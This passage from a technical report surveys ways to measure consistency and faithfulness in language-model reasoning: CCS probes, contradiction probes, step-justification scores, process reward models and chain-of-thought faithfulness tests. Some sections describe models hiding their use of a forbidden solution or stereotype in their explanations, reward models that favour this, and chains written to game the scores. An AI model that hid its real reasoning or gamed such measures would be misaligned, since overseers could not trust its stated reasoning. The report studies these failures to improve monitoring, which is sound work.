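The second term also penalises justified uncertainty. A probability of 0.5 is right for tomorrow's coin toss but receives a penalty of 0.25, so the method suits settled questions better than forecasts.

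After training, the program averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ and treats a result above 0.5 as "yes". But a probe with every answer reversed can have an equally low loss, so the loss doesn't determine whether a high result means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues chose the reading that gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could show which reading is correct without labels, presumably because "A and B" is true less often than A.

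The tests of CCS covered six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and common-sense questions, all reduced to two possible answers. Excluding one model that had trained on nine of the ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one label. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%, so CCS recovered only part of the information available in the models.

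A better test of the idea is whether CCS still works when the model's outputs are wrong. Burns and colleagues put a series of incorrectly answered questions before each prompt, hoping that the models would imitate the errors. Most didn't, but UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, did. Its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the result one would want from a method that reads what a model represents rather than what it outputs, but it comes from a single, old model.

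### Why the loss doesn't single out truth

Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features of a model's activations besides truth would satisfy the consistency rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself gives no reason to believe this. Their argument is easiest to see with four questions and two probes, one that tracks truth and one that tracks whether the question mentions Australia. Each cell gives $p(x^+)$ and then $p(x^-)$:

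| Question | Truth probe | Australia probe |
|---|---|---|
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Ankara the capital of Turkey? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Istanbul the capital of Turkey? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have a loss of zero, though the Australia probe is right only half the time. All 16 ways to answer four questions with "yes" or "no" have zero loss. In general, let $h$ be any function that gives each question a 0 or a 1, and set $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The first term is then $(h(q) - h(q))^2 = 0$, and the second is zero because either $h(q)$ or $1 - h(q)$ is zero.

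Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem to cover them. It shows that for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers. The proof replaces both of the original probe's probabilities $p$ with $1-p$ wherever that probe disagrees with the chosen answers. For example, a pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and both sums differ from 1 by 0.1. The second term of the original loss does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it slightly favours low numbers, so the theorem uses a symmetrical version of the loss without this bias.

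The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If mentioning Australia shifted the "Yes" and "No" activations by the same amount, a linear probe would score the two texts alike, but the loss requires opposite scores. A linear probe can therefore follow a feature only if the activations also encode how that feature combines with the final answer. Defenders of CCS might have hoped that few features besides truth would meet this condition.

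The experiments did not support that hope. Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They compared CCS with two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points vary most, and k-means, which sorts them into clusters. On the unmodified prompts, all three could tell positive reviews from negative ones. With the random words added, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes had sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and some of those probes did so with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes that sorted by the added word differed from the others only in their random starting values.

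In a more realistic version, each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave a random opinion of hers, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, Alice answered example questions correctly except when a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on company texts while remaining accurate on other topics, but PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer. Even without a planted distraction, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. Someone using CCS on questions with unknown answers could not tell which of the two wordings to use.

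Perhaps the most damaging finding for contradiction scoring is that CCS made similar predictions to PCA, which takes no account of whether probabilities sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's observation that PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. If so, most of the success came from building pairs of opposite texts and removing the effect of the final word, and the consistency loss added very little.

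One reply is that a probe tested on "and", "or" and "if" as well as negation would have fewer ways to go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues agree that extra rules could eliminate distractions like "Banana", but they doubt that the rules would isolate the model's own knowledge, because representing what various people believe helps a model predict human text. Someone who thinks the earth is flat can hold beliefs that obey every rule of logic, and a probe that tracked those beliefs would pass the tests.

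Burns has suggested that there may be only a handful of such truth-like features, in which case researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be too many to list, because a model has to represent the views of many political groups, cultures and superstitions. Their experiments don't settle the question because, as they point out, the "Alice" probes may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. That would still be a failure of CCS, but it wouldn't show that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

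The remaining option is to train probes on labels, which worked well throughout these experiments. But labelling requires someone who knows the answers, and CCS was meant for cases where nobody does.

### Consistently harmful

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use CCS for a different purpose. They ask whether a model's activations keep harmful statements apart from safe ones. Each test pairs a safe statement with a harmful one, such as "Feminists advocate equality" and a claim that they hate men. Following each statement with "Yes" and with "No" gives four texts and four probe scores, written here as $s_Y$ and $s_N$ for the safe statement and $h_Y$ and $h_N$ for the harmful one. Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so $s_Y$ should be close to $h_N$, and $s_N$ to $h_Y$. Polar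 consistency measures the departure from this:

$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_Y - h_N)^2 + (s_N - h_Y)^2\big]\cdot \operatorname{sign}(s_Y - h_Y)\cdot \operatorname{sign}(h_N - s_N)$$

The contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

$$CI = s_Y h_Y + s_N h_N$$

Despite the name of the first metric, values near zero are the good ones for both. The first two rows below are illustrations from the paper, and the last two apply its formulas to other cases:

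| Pattern | $s_Y$ | $s_N$ | $h_Y$ | $h_N$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Accepts both | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

A model that consistently favours harmful statements scores almost as well as one that consistently favours safe ones, because the CCS loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Reversing all four scores changes neither metric as long as each "Yes" and "No" pair sums to 1. Only accuracy, which requires labels, distinguishes the first two rows. An undecided probe gets a perfect polar consistency score, so that metric is of little use without the other.

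The sign in the first formula also doesn't work quite as Sadiekh and colleagues intend. They say a negative value means the model accepts both statements, but the value in the last row is positive. The value can be negative only when the probe's "Yes" and "No" scores for a statement don't sum to 1, which is a fault in the probe as much as in the model.

The 16 models scored on these metrics had between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. In the models above 2 billion, 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in the smaller models. Even where the larger models reached that accuracy, their median contradiction index was 0.41, not far below the 0.50 of an undecided probe. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score better on both metrics.

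As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models this shifted the two metrics by an average of 0.27 and 0.32, whereas rephrasing the pairs shifted them by only 0.03 and 0.07. So the metrics depend on the word that makes the statements opposites. But the control edits the text rather than the activations, so any link between the probe's scores and the model's later behaviour is still at most a correlation.

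### Contradictions the model reads

A model's activations can also respond to a contradiction in the text it is reading. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of short stories from research on human readers. In one version Mary is a strict vegetarian, in the other she never worries about her diet, and in both she orders a cheeseburger. The researchers trained linear probes on labelled stories to tell the incoherent version from the coherent one, using the activations at the end of the cheeseburger sentence. Across six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the probes were right 80–96% of the time.

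The models' own ratings were much less informative. On a seven-point scale of coherence, Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61, but for four of the six models the averages differed by less than a point. Asking for a true-or-false answer didn't help. The two reasoning models also sometimes flagged harmless details, such as a man exercising before and after his walks.

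These results don't establish that the models notice the contradiction and fail to report it. The researchers chose where in the story to apply the probe, whereas a model rating a whole story has to locate the contradiction. By the last word of the story, probe accuracy had fallen to 60–82%. The probe may also have detected surprise rather than incoherence. A third version of each story keeps the vegetarian passage but explains it away by adding that Joan overheard people discussing a vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The cheeseburger is then consistent with the story, but it still follows talk of health food. Probes distinguished this version from the incoherent one only 41–64% of the time, where 50% is chance. The evidence is correlational and comes from 25 pairs of stories, but it suggests that a contradiction monitor built on such probes would raise false alarms at consistent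 plot twists.

Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, put pairs of sentences into the frame "Since …, therefore …" and averaged the surprisal of the main words in the second sentence. The surprisal of a word $w$ after a context $C$ is $-\log P(w \mid C)$, which is high when the model gave the word a low probability. They measured the correlation between average surprisal and contradiction with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen contradictory pair has a higher average than a randomly chosen compatible one.

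For four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, accuracy was 67–70% on a standard collection of human-written sentence pairs and 98–100% on simple facts, such as "The capital of Malta is Valletta" followed by "The capital of Malta is Brasília". But the second sentence there is false as well as contradictory, so surprisal could identify many such sentences without the first one. Accuracy dropped when Shi and colleagues swapped the order, so that the true sentence contradicted the false one before it.

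The measure failed on simple negation. After "John is not in the kitchen", "kitchen" scored as one of the least surprising words for Llama in "John is in the kitchen", probably because the word had just appeared. The same error occurred after "John is in the bedroom", yet Llama answered correctly when Shi and colleagues asked it directly whether those two sentences contradict each other. With the stories, the internal measure had done better than the model's answer. Neither is reliable enough to check the other, and Shi and colleagues warn that their correlation doesn't show how models detect contradictions.

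### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To show that a signal plays a causal role, researchers must change it and see whether the output changes as predicted. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) does this for a model whose prompt contains a description of a skill and a retrieved text that conflicts with it. The experiment copies activations from a run where the two agree into one where they conflict. Copying them at one selected step of the answer restored much more of the model's preference than copying them at the retrieved text or the skill. Some of this is unsurprising, since the experiment measured the preference at that same step. The result shows that the activations there carry the effect of the conflict, but not that they represent the conflict itself.

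Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, make a more specific prediction. Their models read an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and judge whether a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", is true, false or undetermined. Let $m$ be 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 otherwise, and let $p_a$ and $p_c$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether the assumption and the claim are affirmative or negative. The hypothesis is that the model in effect computes

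$$r = m \cdot p_a \cdot p_c$$

and answers "true" for $+1$, "false" for $-1$ and "undetermined" for 0. For the sentences about John, $r = 1 \times (-1) \times 1 = -1$, so the claim is false.

To test this, Doan and colleagues searched the activations of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, for a set of 64 directions corresponding to each variable. They then copied only that part of the activations from one prompt to another. Suppose the receiving prompt has an affirmative assumption and an affirmative claim, and the donor prompt has a negative assumption and a negative claim. The correct answer to both is "true". If the copied part carries only the claim's polarity, the model should now answer the receiving prompt as if it had an affirmative assumption and a negative claim, which makes the answer "false". If the copied part carries the donor's answer instead, the output would stay "true",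 so the swap can distinguish between the two possibilities.

Doan and colleagues report the worst result across several such controls. Swapping the claim's polarity produced the predicted answer 88.1% of the time in Qwen and 77.0% in Phi, and swapping the assumption's polarity did so 70.2% and 68.3% of the time. This is evidence of a causal role, but the swaps don't always work, and Doan and colleagues note that a successful one can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. The method also falls short of detecting contradictions among a model's own beliefs. The prompt asks for a verdict on a claim, and the search for the directions used the correct answers. The hypothesis also allows at most one assumption to match the claim, so it makes no prediction for a prompt whose assumptions include both "John visited PlaceA" and "John did not visit PlaceA".

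## Scoring steps that do not follow

The scores described so far compare a model's statements with one another or check its activations for contradictions. None of them is designed to catch the inference from Sydney's size to the conclusion that it is the capital. Transition scores are meant to catch such steps, but people often confuse whether a step is justified with whether it is causally active. A step is justified if the statements it rests on give good reason to accept it. It is causally active if changing it changes what the model writes next. A reader can judge from the text whether a step is justified, but testing whether it is causally active takes an experiment on the model.

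Suppose a problem says that Mia buys six tickets at £7 each and pays with a £50 note, and asks how much change she gets. A model writes the four steps below and answers £8. Researchers then alter one step at a time and let the model continue from there, with these invented results:

| Step | Justified? | Altered to | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Six tickets at £7 cost £42. | Yes | "cost £43" | £12 |
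| 2. The £50 note is enough to pay for them. | Yes | "is only just enough" | £8 |
| 3. Mia is going with five friends. | No | "with her family" | £8 |
| 4. The digits of 42 multiply to 8, so the change is £8. | No | "the change is £9" | £9 |

Step 1 is justified and active, and step 2 is justified but idle. The remark about friends is neither justified nor active, because the problem never mentions them and nothing depends on them. Step 4 is active but unjustified. Its answer is correct only because 50 − 42 happens to equal 8. With seven tickets, the same method would give £36 instead of £1. A developer who rewarded correct answers alone would reinforce this unjustified step.

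The last column could differ for another model that wrote the same text. If that model had already computed 50 − 42 internally, altering step 4 might change nothing.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, draw a similar distinction for whole chains of thought. A chain may be easy to check but play no part in producing the answer, or the answer may depend on a chain too vague to check. In either case, a reader cannot use the chain to verify how the model solved the problem.

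### Scoring the support for a step

A program that scores justification must first split the chain into steps, usually by a crude rule. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats every non-empty line as one step. Where the splits fall can change the score. A judge that reads step 4 as a single unit may give it credit for the correct multiplication, whereas splitting it at the comma isolates the bad inference. Splitting too finely leaves fragments such as "so the change is £8", which cannot be judged without the surrounding text.

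The program also has to choose what counts as a premise for each step. If only the previous step counts, a correct step such as "£50 − £42 = £8" fails when it comes after a remark about Mia's friends. If everything earlier counts, an invented claim such as "Mia is going with five friends" can justify a later one such as "six people are going".

Including the problem statement among the premises can also let badly reasoned steps pass. The correct answer to a well-posed maths problem always follows from the problem, so a perfect checker given the whole problem would approve "the change is £8" however the model arrived at it. Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had the model number its statements and cite the ones each step uses, then gave the checker only those. Under that rule, step 4 would fail because it would have to follow from the digits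 of 42.

Once the premises are chosen, an NLI model can estimate the probability that they entail the step. A low probability of contradiction is not enough, since nothing in the problem contradicts the claim about Mia's friends. ROSCOE, a collection of chain scores from Golovneva and colleagues (2022), includes scores based on contradiction, which would not flag that claim. ReCEval, from Prasad and colleagues (2023), scores whether the premises in a step entail its conclusion and, separately, whether the step makes the answer easier to predict, which the claim about Mia's friends does not.

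Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, also run an NLI model over pairs of steps, but they keep only its uncertainty:

$$H_{ij} = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $k$ runs over entailment, contradiction and neutral. They compare the pattern of these values with the pattern in a reference chain, selected by hand for its correct answer and clear structure. A score of 100 means that the patterns match. Across eight models, the average score had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.88 with accuracy on three standard benchmarks. Eight models is a small sample, though, and stronger models tend to do better on almost any measure of quality.

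The formula also loses the distinction that matters most here, between entailment and contradiction. $H$ is 0.16 bits whether the classifier assigns 98% probability to entailment or to contradiction, with the rest split evenly between the other two labels. A chain whose steps contradict one another could therefore match a reference chain whose steps follow from one another.

Formal checkers use logic instead of a classifier. VeriCoT, a 2025 method by Feng and colleagues, translates reasoning steps into formal statements and, according to Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, tests them for consistency to detect any that are unsupported or inconsistent. Ali and colleagues used a solver on logic puzzles. If the translation is correct, the solver determines exactly whether a statement follows from the clues, but it does not test whether the model had any reason for the statement. If a puzzle has only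 one solution, every true statement about that solution passes, including one the model guessed.

### From step scores to a chain score

The general objective at the start of the report uses the average transition score, but averaging is only one way to combine steps, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Here are three hypothetical chains:

| Chain | Step scores | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
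| One bad leap | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Shaky throughout | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Long and fairly solid | Twenty steps at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The average ranks the chain with the bad leap above the shaky one, while the minimum reverses the order. For a proof, the minimum seems more accurate because one broken step leaves the conclusion unsupported. The average is also easy to inflate. Adding ten trivial steps with scores of 0.98 to the first chain would raise its average from 0.79 to 0.92 without fixing the leap.

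Like the maximum contradiction score, though, the minimum can depend on a single classifier error, and a longer chain gives more chances for one. The product makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are, since it is then the probability that the whole chain is right. It ranks the long chain last, which is correct in that case. But if a score of 0.90 only means that a step "looks fine", the product penalises length for no reason.

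### Process reward models

A process reward model learns to score steps from examples, so nobody has to choose premises or write an entailment rule. Its usual target is the probability that a solution is correct up to step $k$, given the problem $x$:

$$r(x, y_{1:k}) = P(y_{1:k}\ \text{is correct} \mid x)$$

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the complete solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues, helped to establish step-by-step scoring for mathematics and released PRM800K, a dataset of labels for individual steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), labels for steps give denser feedback than labels for answers, but they are harder to collect, and a badly specified process reward is easier to exploit.

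In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) investigated what reward models learn to respond to. They scored solutions to maths problems, altered part of the input and scored the solutions again. Using a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, they measured the absolute change in score for 32 sampled solutions to each problem.

Deleting the problem statement generally changed the scores least. Substituting a different problem changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones changed them most, particularly on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Deleting parts of the solution also had large effects. Deleting the second half often changed the scores more than deleting the first half, and deleting everything except the final answer changed them more than any other deletion.

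Xu and colleagues then tested whether these changes affect which answer is chosen. A base model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the one with the highest score. The table shows the average percentage accuracy of the chosen answers across four benchmarks. The Skywork reward model chose from 16 solutions, while the two Llama reward models chose from eight solutions written by a much weaker base model.

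| What the reward model saw | Skywork, process | Llama, outcome | Llama, process |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Problem and full solution | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Problem removed | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of solution removed | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of solution removed | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Different problem | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

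(The paper prints averages of 64.5 and 64.7 for the last two Skywork entries, but the benchmark scores beside them average 65.5 and 64.5.)

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess coherence and structure more than whether a solution answers the problem, but the results support a narrower claim. When the numbers in a problem change, the old solution is usually wrong, so the score ought to change. If a reward model ignored the problem, changing the numbers would have had no effect. When the problem was missing, the Llama outcome model also lost 3.0 of the 10.4 points it had gained over a single solution. Skywork lost almost none of its gain, but that gain was only 3.0 points.

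The small effect of deleting the problem also has a fairly innocent explanation, which is that written solutions tend to repeat the information they need. Anyone who reads "Six tickets at £7 cost £42" can reconstruct most of Mia's problem. The high score is still worrying, because a reward model that has to guess the problem from the solution would score a careful solution to a misread problem as if it were correct.

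"Causality" in the paper's title refers to the link between a problem and its solution. A reward model of this kind takes only text as input, so its score cannot show whether the steps had a causal effect in the model that wrote them. The score is also an unreliable measure of whether the steps are justified. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Causal Reward Adjustment* that process reward models can give high scores to logically incorrect reasoning. They try to correct the scores using features found in the reward model's activations.

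### Steps left out because they are obvious

"The tickets cost £42, so Mia gets £8 change" leaves out the £50 note and the subtraction, but no reader would complain. Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme, and such arguments are common in ordinary reasoning. This one would count as unsupported under a strict entailment score, and a model trained on that score would learn to spell out what readers already know.

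A scorer that can add any unstated premise can make any inference valid. For example, "Sydney is Australia's largest city, so it is the capital" becomes valid if the scorer adds the premise that a country's largest city is its capital. The scorer therefore has to decide whether the missing premise is true and obvious enough to omit. That takes knowledge of the world as well as logic, which weakens the main advantage of these scores, that nobody needs to know the right answers.

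Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, define missing steps by reference to a reader. Their coverage rating, from 0 to 4, asks whether someone with the expertise of the person who set the task could follow the chain to the model's answer without any further non-trivial reasoning. Their legibility rating asks whether that person could understand the text at all. Another language model does the rating. Its instructions include these examples, in which the problem asks in English for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, and the model answers 5:

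| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and does the whole calculation | 4 | 4 |
| Does the calculation without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Says only that it must compute √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the whole argument in German | 0 | 4 |
| Gives the whole argument, then rejects it for an invented law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last chain gets full marks although it ends by contradicting the model's answer. Emmons and colleagues use coverage to test whether a person could find the relevant reasoning in the text, and they leave contradictions to other tests. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the written reasoning led to the answer, so a complete proof written after the model had settled on its answer would still score 4. To reduce that risk, they rate only correct answers to hard problems, where the model presumably needs its written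 reasoning.

Five models from 2025 had average coverage between 95% and 99% of the maximum. The rater flagged some real gaps, such as chains in which Qwen3 235B seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, or claimed to recall a textbook result without explaining it. Emmons and colleagues point out that the rater's ability implicitly determines which steps a chain may skip. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as rater changed coverage by at most a little over a point. But both are strong models and may find steps obvious that a human reader would not. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on the ratings, because a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target.

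Sufficiency of Reasoning, a test by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, needs no rubric. A program deletes the answer from a chain and asks a second model to infer it, once with the original question and once from the chain alone. The chain scores 1 if the two inferred answers match and 0 otherwise. They acknowledge that the test is lenient, since a chain can pass with steps missing. A model could also pass by copying the question into its chain, so they built a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question first.

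This test gives a chain credit when removing the question makes no difference, whereas Xu and colleagues count the same result against reward models. Both judgements are reasonable, because a complete chain repeats whatever it needs from the question, but someone who reads only the chain cannot tell whether it repeated the question correctly.

### Deleting, corrupting and reordering steps

The standard tests of causal activity come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023). Lanham and colleagues cut the chain off at different points and made the model answer early, inserted mistakes into steps, or replaced the chain with meaningless filler of the same length. If the final answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the part they removed or changed.

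Each intervention can miss a step that matters. If a chain calculates the same total twice, deleting either calculation may leave the answer unchanged, although deleting both would change it. When a mistake is inserted, the model may notice and correct it. For example, if someone changes £42 to £43 in a careful model's chain, the model might redo the multiplication and still answer £8. The measure then gives the same result for a model that reads its reasoning critically as for one that ignores it.

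Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues turn early answering into a continuous score. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ fragments of the chain, and $p_T$ its probability after the whole chain. Their Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, applied here to "this answer" against "any other answer". Suppose we cut the ticket chain after each step instead of each fragment, and the probability of "£8" is 10% after the first three steps and 95% after the fourth. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence between 10% and 95% is 0.62, so CIR is $(3 \times 0.62 + 0)/4 \approx 0.47$. If the probability had been 95% all along, CIR would be zero. In the first case the score is high because of step 4,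 the bad inference. CIR gives no credit for good reasons and takes none away for bad ones.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured CIR before and after training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 reasoning tasks with a reward for correct answers. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17.

They then retrained the model without letting it reason. On tasks where both CIR and sufficiency had ended below 0.15, it did about as well or slightly better, with an average difference of 5 percentage points. On tasks where either score had ended high, the reasoning version was ahead by 18 points. This is the best reason to trust the measure, because it links low scores to an independent test of whether the model needed reasoning to learn the task. However, the main results come from one small model, and many of the tasks are short puzzles.

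A common objection to deleting or corrupting steps is that both change the information in the prompt as well as the reasoning. A model whose answer changes might depend on its reasoning, or it might just have lost a useful number. Yu, Chen and colleagues therefore keep every step and shuffle the order. If $\ell(s)$ is the average log-probability of the words in the original answer after chain $s$, and $\tilde s^{(1)},\dots,\tilde s^{(M)}$ are shuffled versions of the chain, the score is

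$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(\tilde s^{(j)}\big)$$

A high score means the answer became less likely when the steps were shuffled. Each chain is shuffled twice, and chains with fewer than four steps are left out.

To compare the methods, they inserted one sentence that gave away the answer at different places in a chain. Depending on the place, the early-answering score varied between 0.25 and 0.68, the inserted-mistake score between 0.36 and 0.54, and the shuffling score only between 0.07 and 0.12. They take this as evidence that shuffling isolates causal reliance. But the shuffling scores are much smaller overall, and the largest was 1.7 times the smallest, compared with 1.5 times for inserted mistakes. It also isn't clear that an ideal score should stay constant, because a model that learns the answer in the second line has less need of the lines after it.

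Shuffling the steps can also miss reasoning that the answer depends on. If a chain works out the prices of four items and then adds them, all four prices affect the answer, but their order doesn't matter. If the last line of a chain states the answer, the shuffled version states it too, and the model can copy it. Another problem arises when Yu, Chen and colleagues use the score in training, because a frozen copy of the original model supplies the probabilities. The score then measures how much the order of the steps affects the frozen copy's predictions, and the newly trained model may have produced its answer differently.

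All these measures can also serve as training rewards. However, a model can raise its early-answering score by writing less informative reasoning chains, and its inserted-mistake score by correcting itself less often.

### Tracing an answer to the prompt

Researchers can also edit the prompt, rather than the chain, and check whether the chain mentions what changed the answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025), presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, does this to give a reward model evidence that the text alone lacks. In one of its two settings, a model answers a maths question and is told not to use the solutions in a "Math Book" in its prompt, which contains the answer's solution. In the other, BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with "his" or "her" and must not rely on stereotypes about the profession mentioned.

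In both settings, the reward model scores correct answers above incorrect ones but lowers the score of a correct answer that mentions using the book, so the highest reward goes to a response that uses the book without saying so. Even before further training, Llama 3.1 8B was 18.1 percentage points more accurate when the solution was available, while the share of chains that acknowledged using it rose by only 1.6 points.

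Ferreira and colleagues run each prompt a second time with the forbidden information removed. They replace the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". If the model's answer changes, they take this as evidence that the information caused the original answer. Before the reward model scores the original response, they add an admission that the model used the book or the stereotype. One version of the method adds this admission whenever the two answers differ. A more selective version adds it only if the first answer is correct in Math Book, or stereotypical in BiasQA, and the second is not. For Math Book, the selective version therefore requires the correct answer.

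They ranked sampled responses by the resulting scores and trained Llama to prefer the high-ranked ones. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations with the larger of their two reward models. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the model gave the cued answer only when the cue was present and its chain of thought didn't mention the cue. "Majority" means the most common outcome among 16 sampled responses.

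| Training | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Disclaimer if answers differ | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Selective disclaimer | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

The ordinary reward model made the explanations less faithful in all four columns. The disclaimers reversed this in BiasQA but had little effect in Math Book, where the simpler version made the explanations slightly less faithful. Ferreira and colleagues describe the selective version as less noisy. Two answers to a hard maths problem can differ for many reasons, so a difference alone is weak evidence that the model cheated.

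The test also misses a model that could have solved the problem but copied the solution anyway, since its answer is the same in both runs. Someone must also know which part of the prompt to remove. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a language model could find and rewrite the suspicious parts, but they haven't shown that this works. *Faithful Serum* (2026) also finds that explanations are often unfaithful when it compares them with counterfactual prompts. It tries to improve the explanations without training, by steering the model's attention toward the words that an attribution method identifies as important.

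Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, dispense with a chosen cue and estimate how much every word of the question influenced the answer. They do the same for an explanation that the model writes afterwards. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two importance ranks of word $i$, and the question has $m$ words, the score is the rank correlation

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

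The explanation comes after the answer, so changing any step in it could not affect the answer. The score measures only whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same words.

Admoni and colleagues collected 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. The average correlation between the importance of input words to the answer and their importance to the explanation was between 0.11 and 0.22 when they estimated importance by masking words, and between 0.39 and 0.46 when they used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Training a model to improve one of these scores didn't improve the other, so the two methods capture different senses of "the words that influenced the answer". The scores were also almost identical for right and wrong answers, with average differences of 0.011 or less. A model that answers wrongly because it relies on the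 wrong word can still get a high score if its explanation depends on the same word.

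## When lower inconsistency means higher accuracy

None of the scores described so far guarantees that a model with a better score is more accurate. For probabilities, though, removing an inconsistency is guaranteed to reduce the total error, whatever the facts turn out to be, as long as the correction changes the probabilities as little as possible.

### The smallest correction

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to A and a 50% chance to "not A". The two should sum to 1, and the closest pair that does is 60% and 40%. The Brier score measures error by squaring the distance between each probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. These are the totals for the original pair, the corrected pair and one other consistent pair:

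| P(A), P(not A) | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0, 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |

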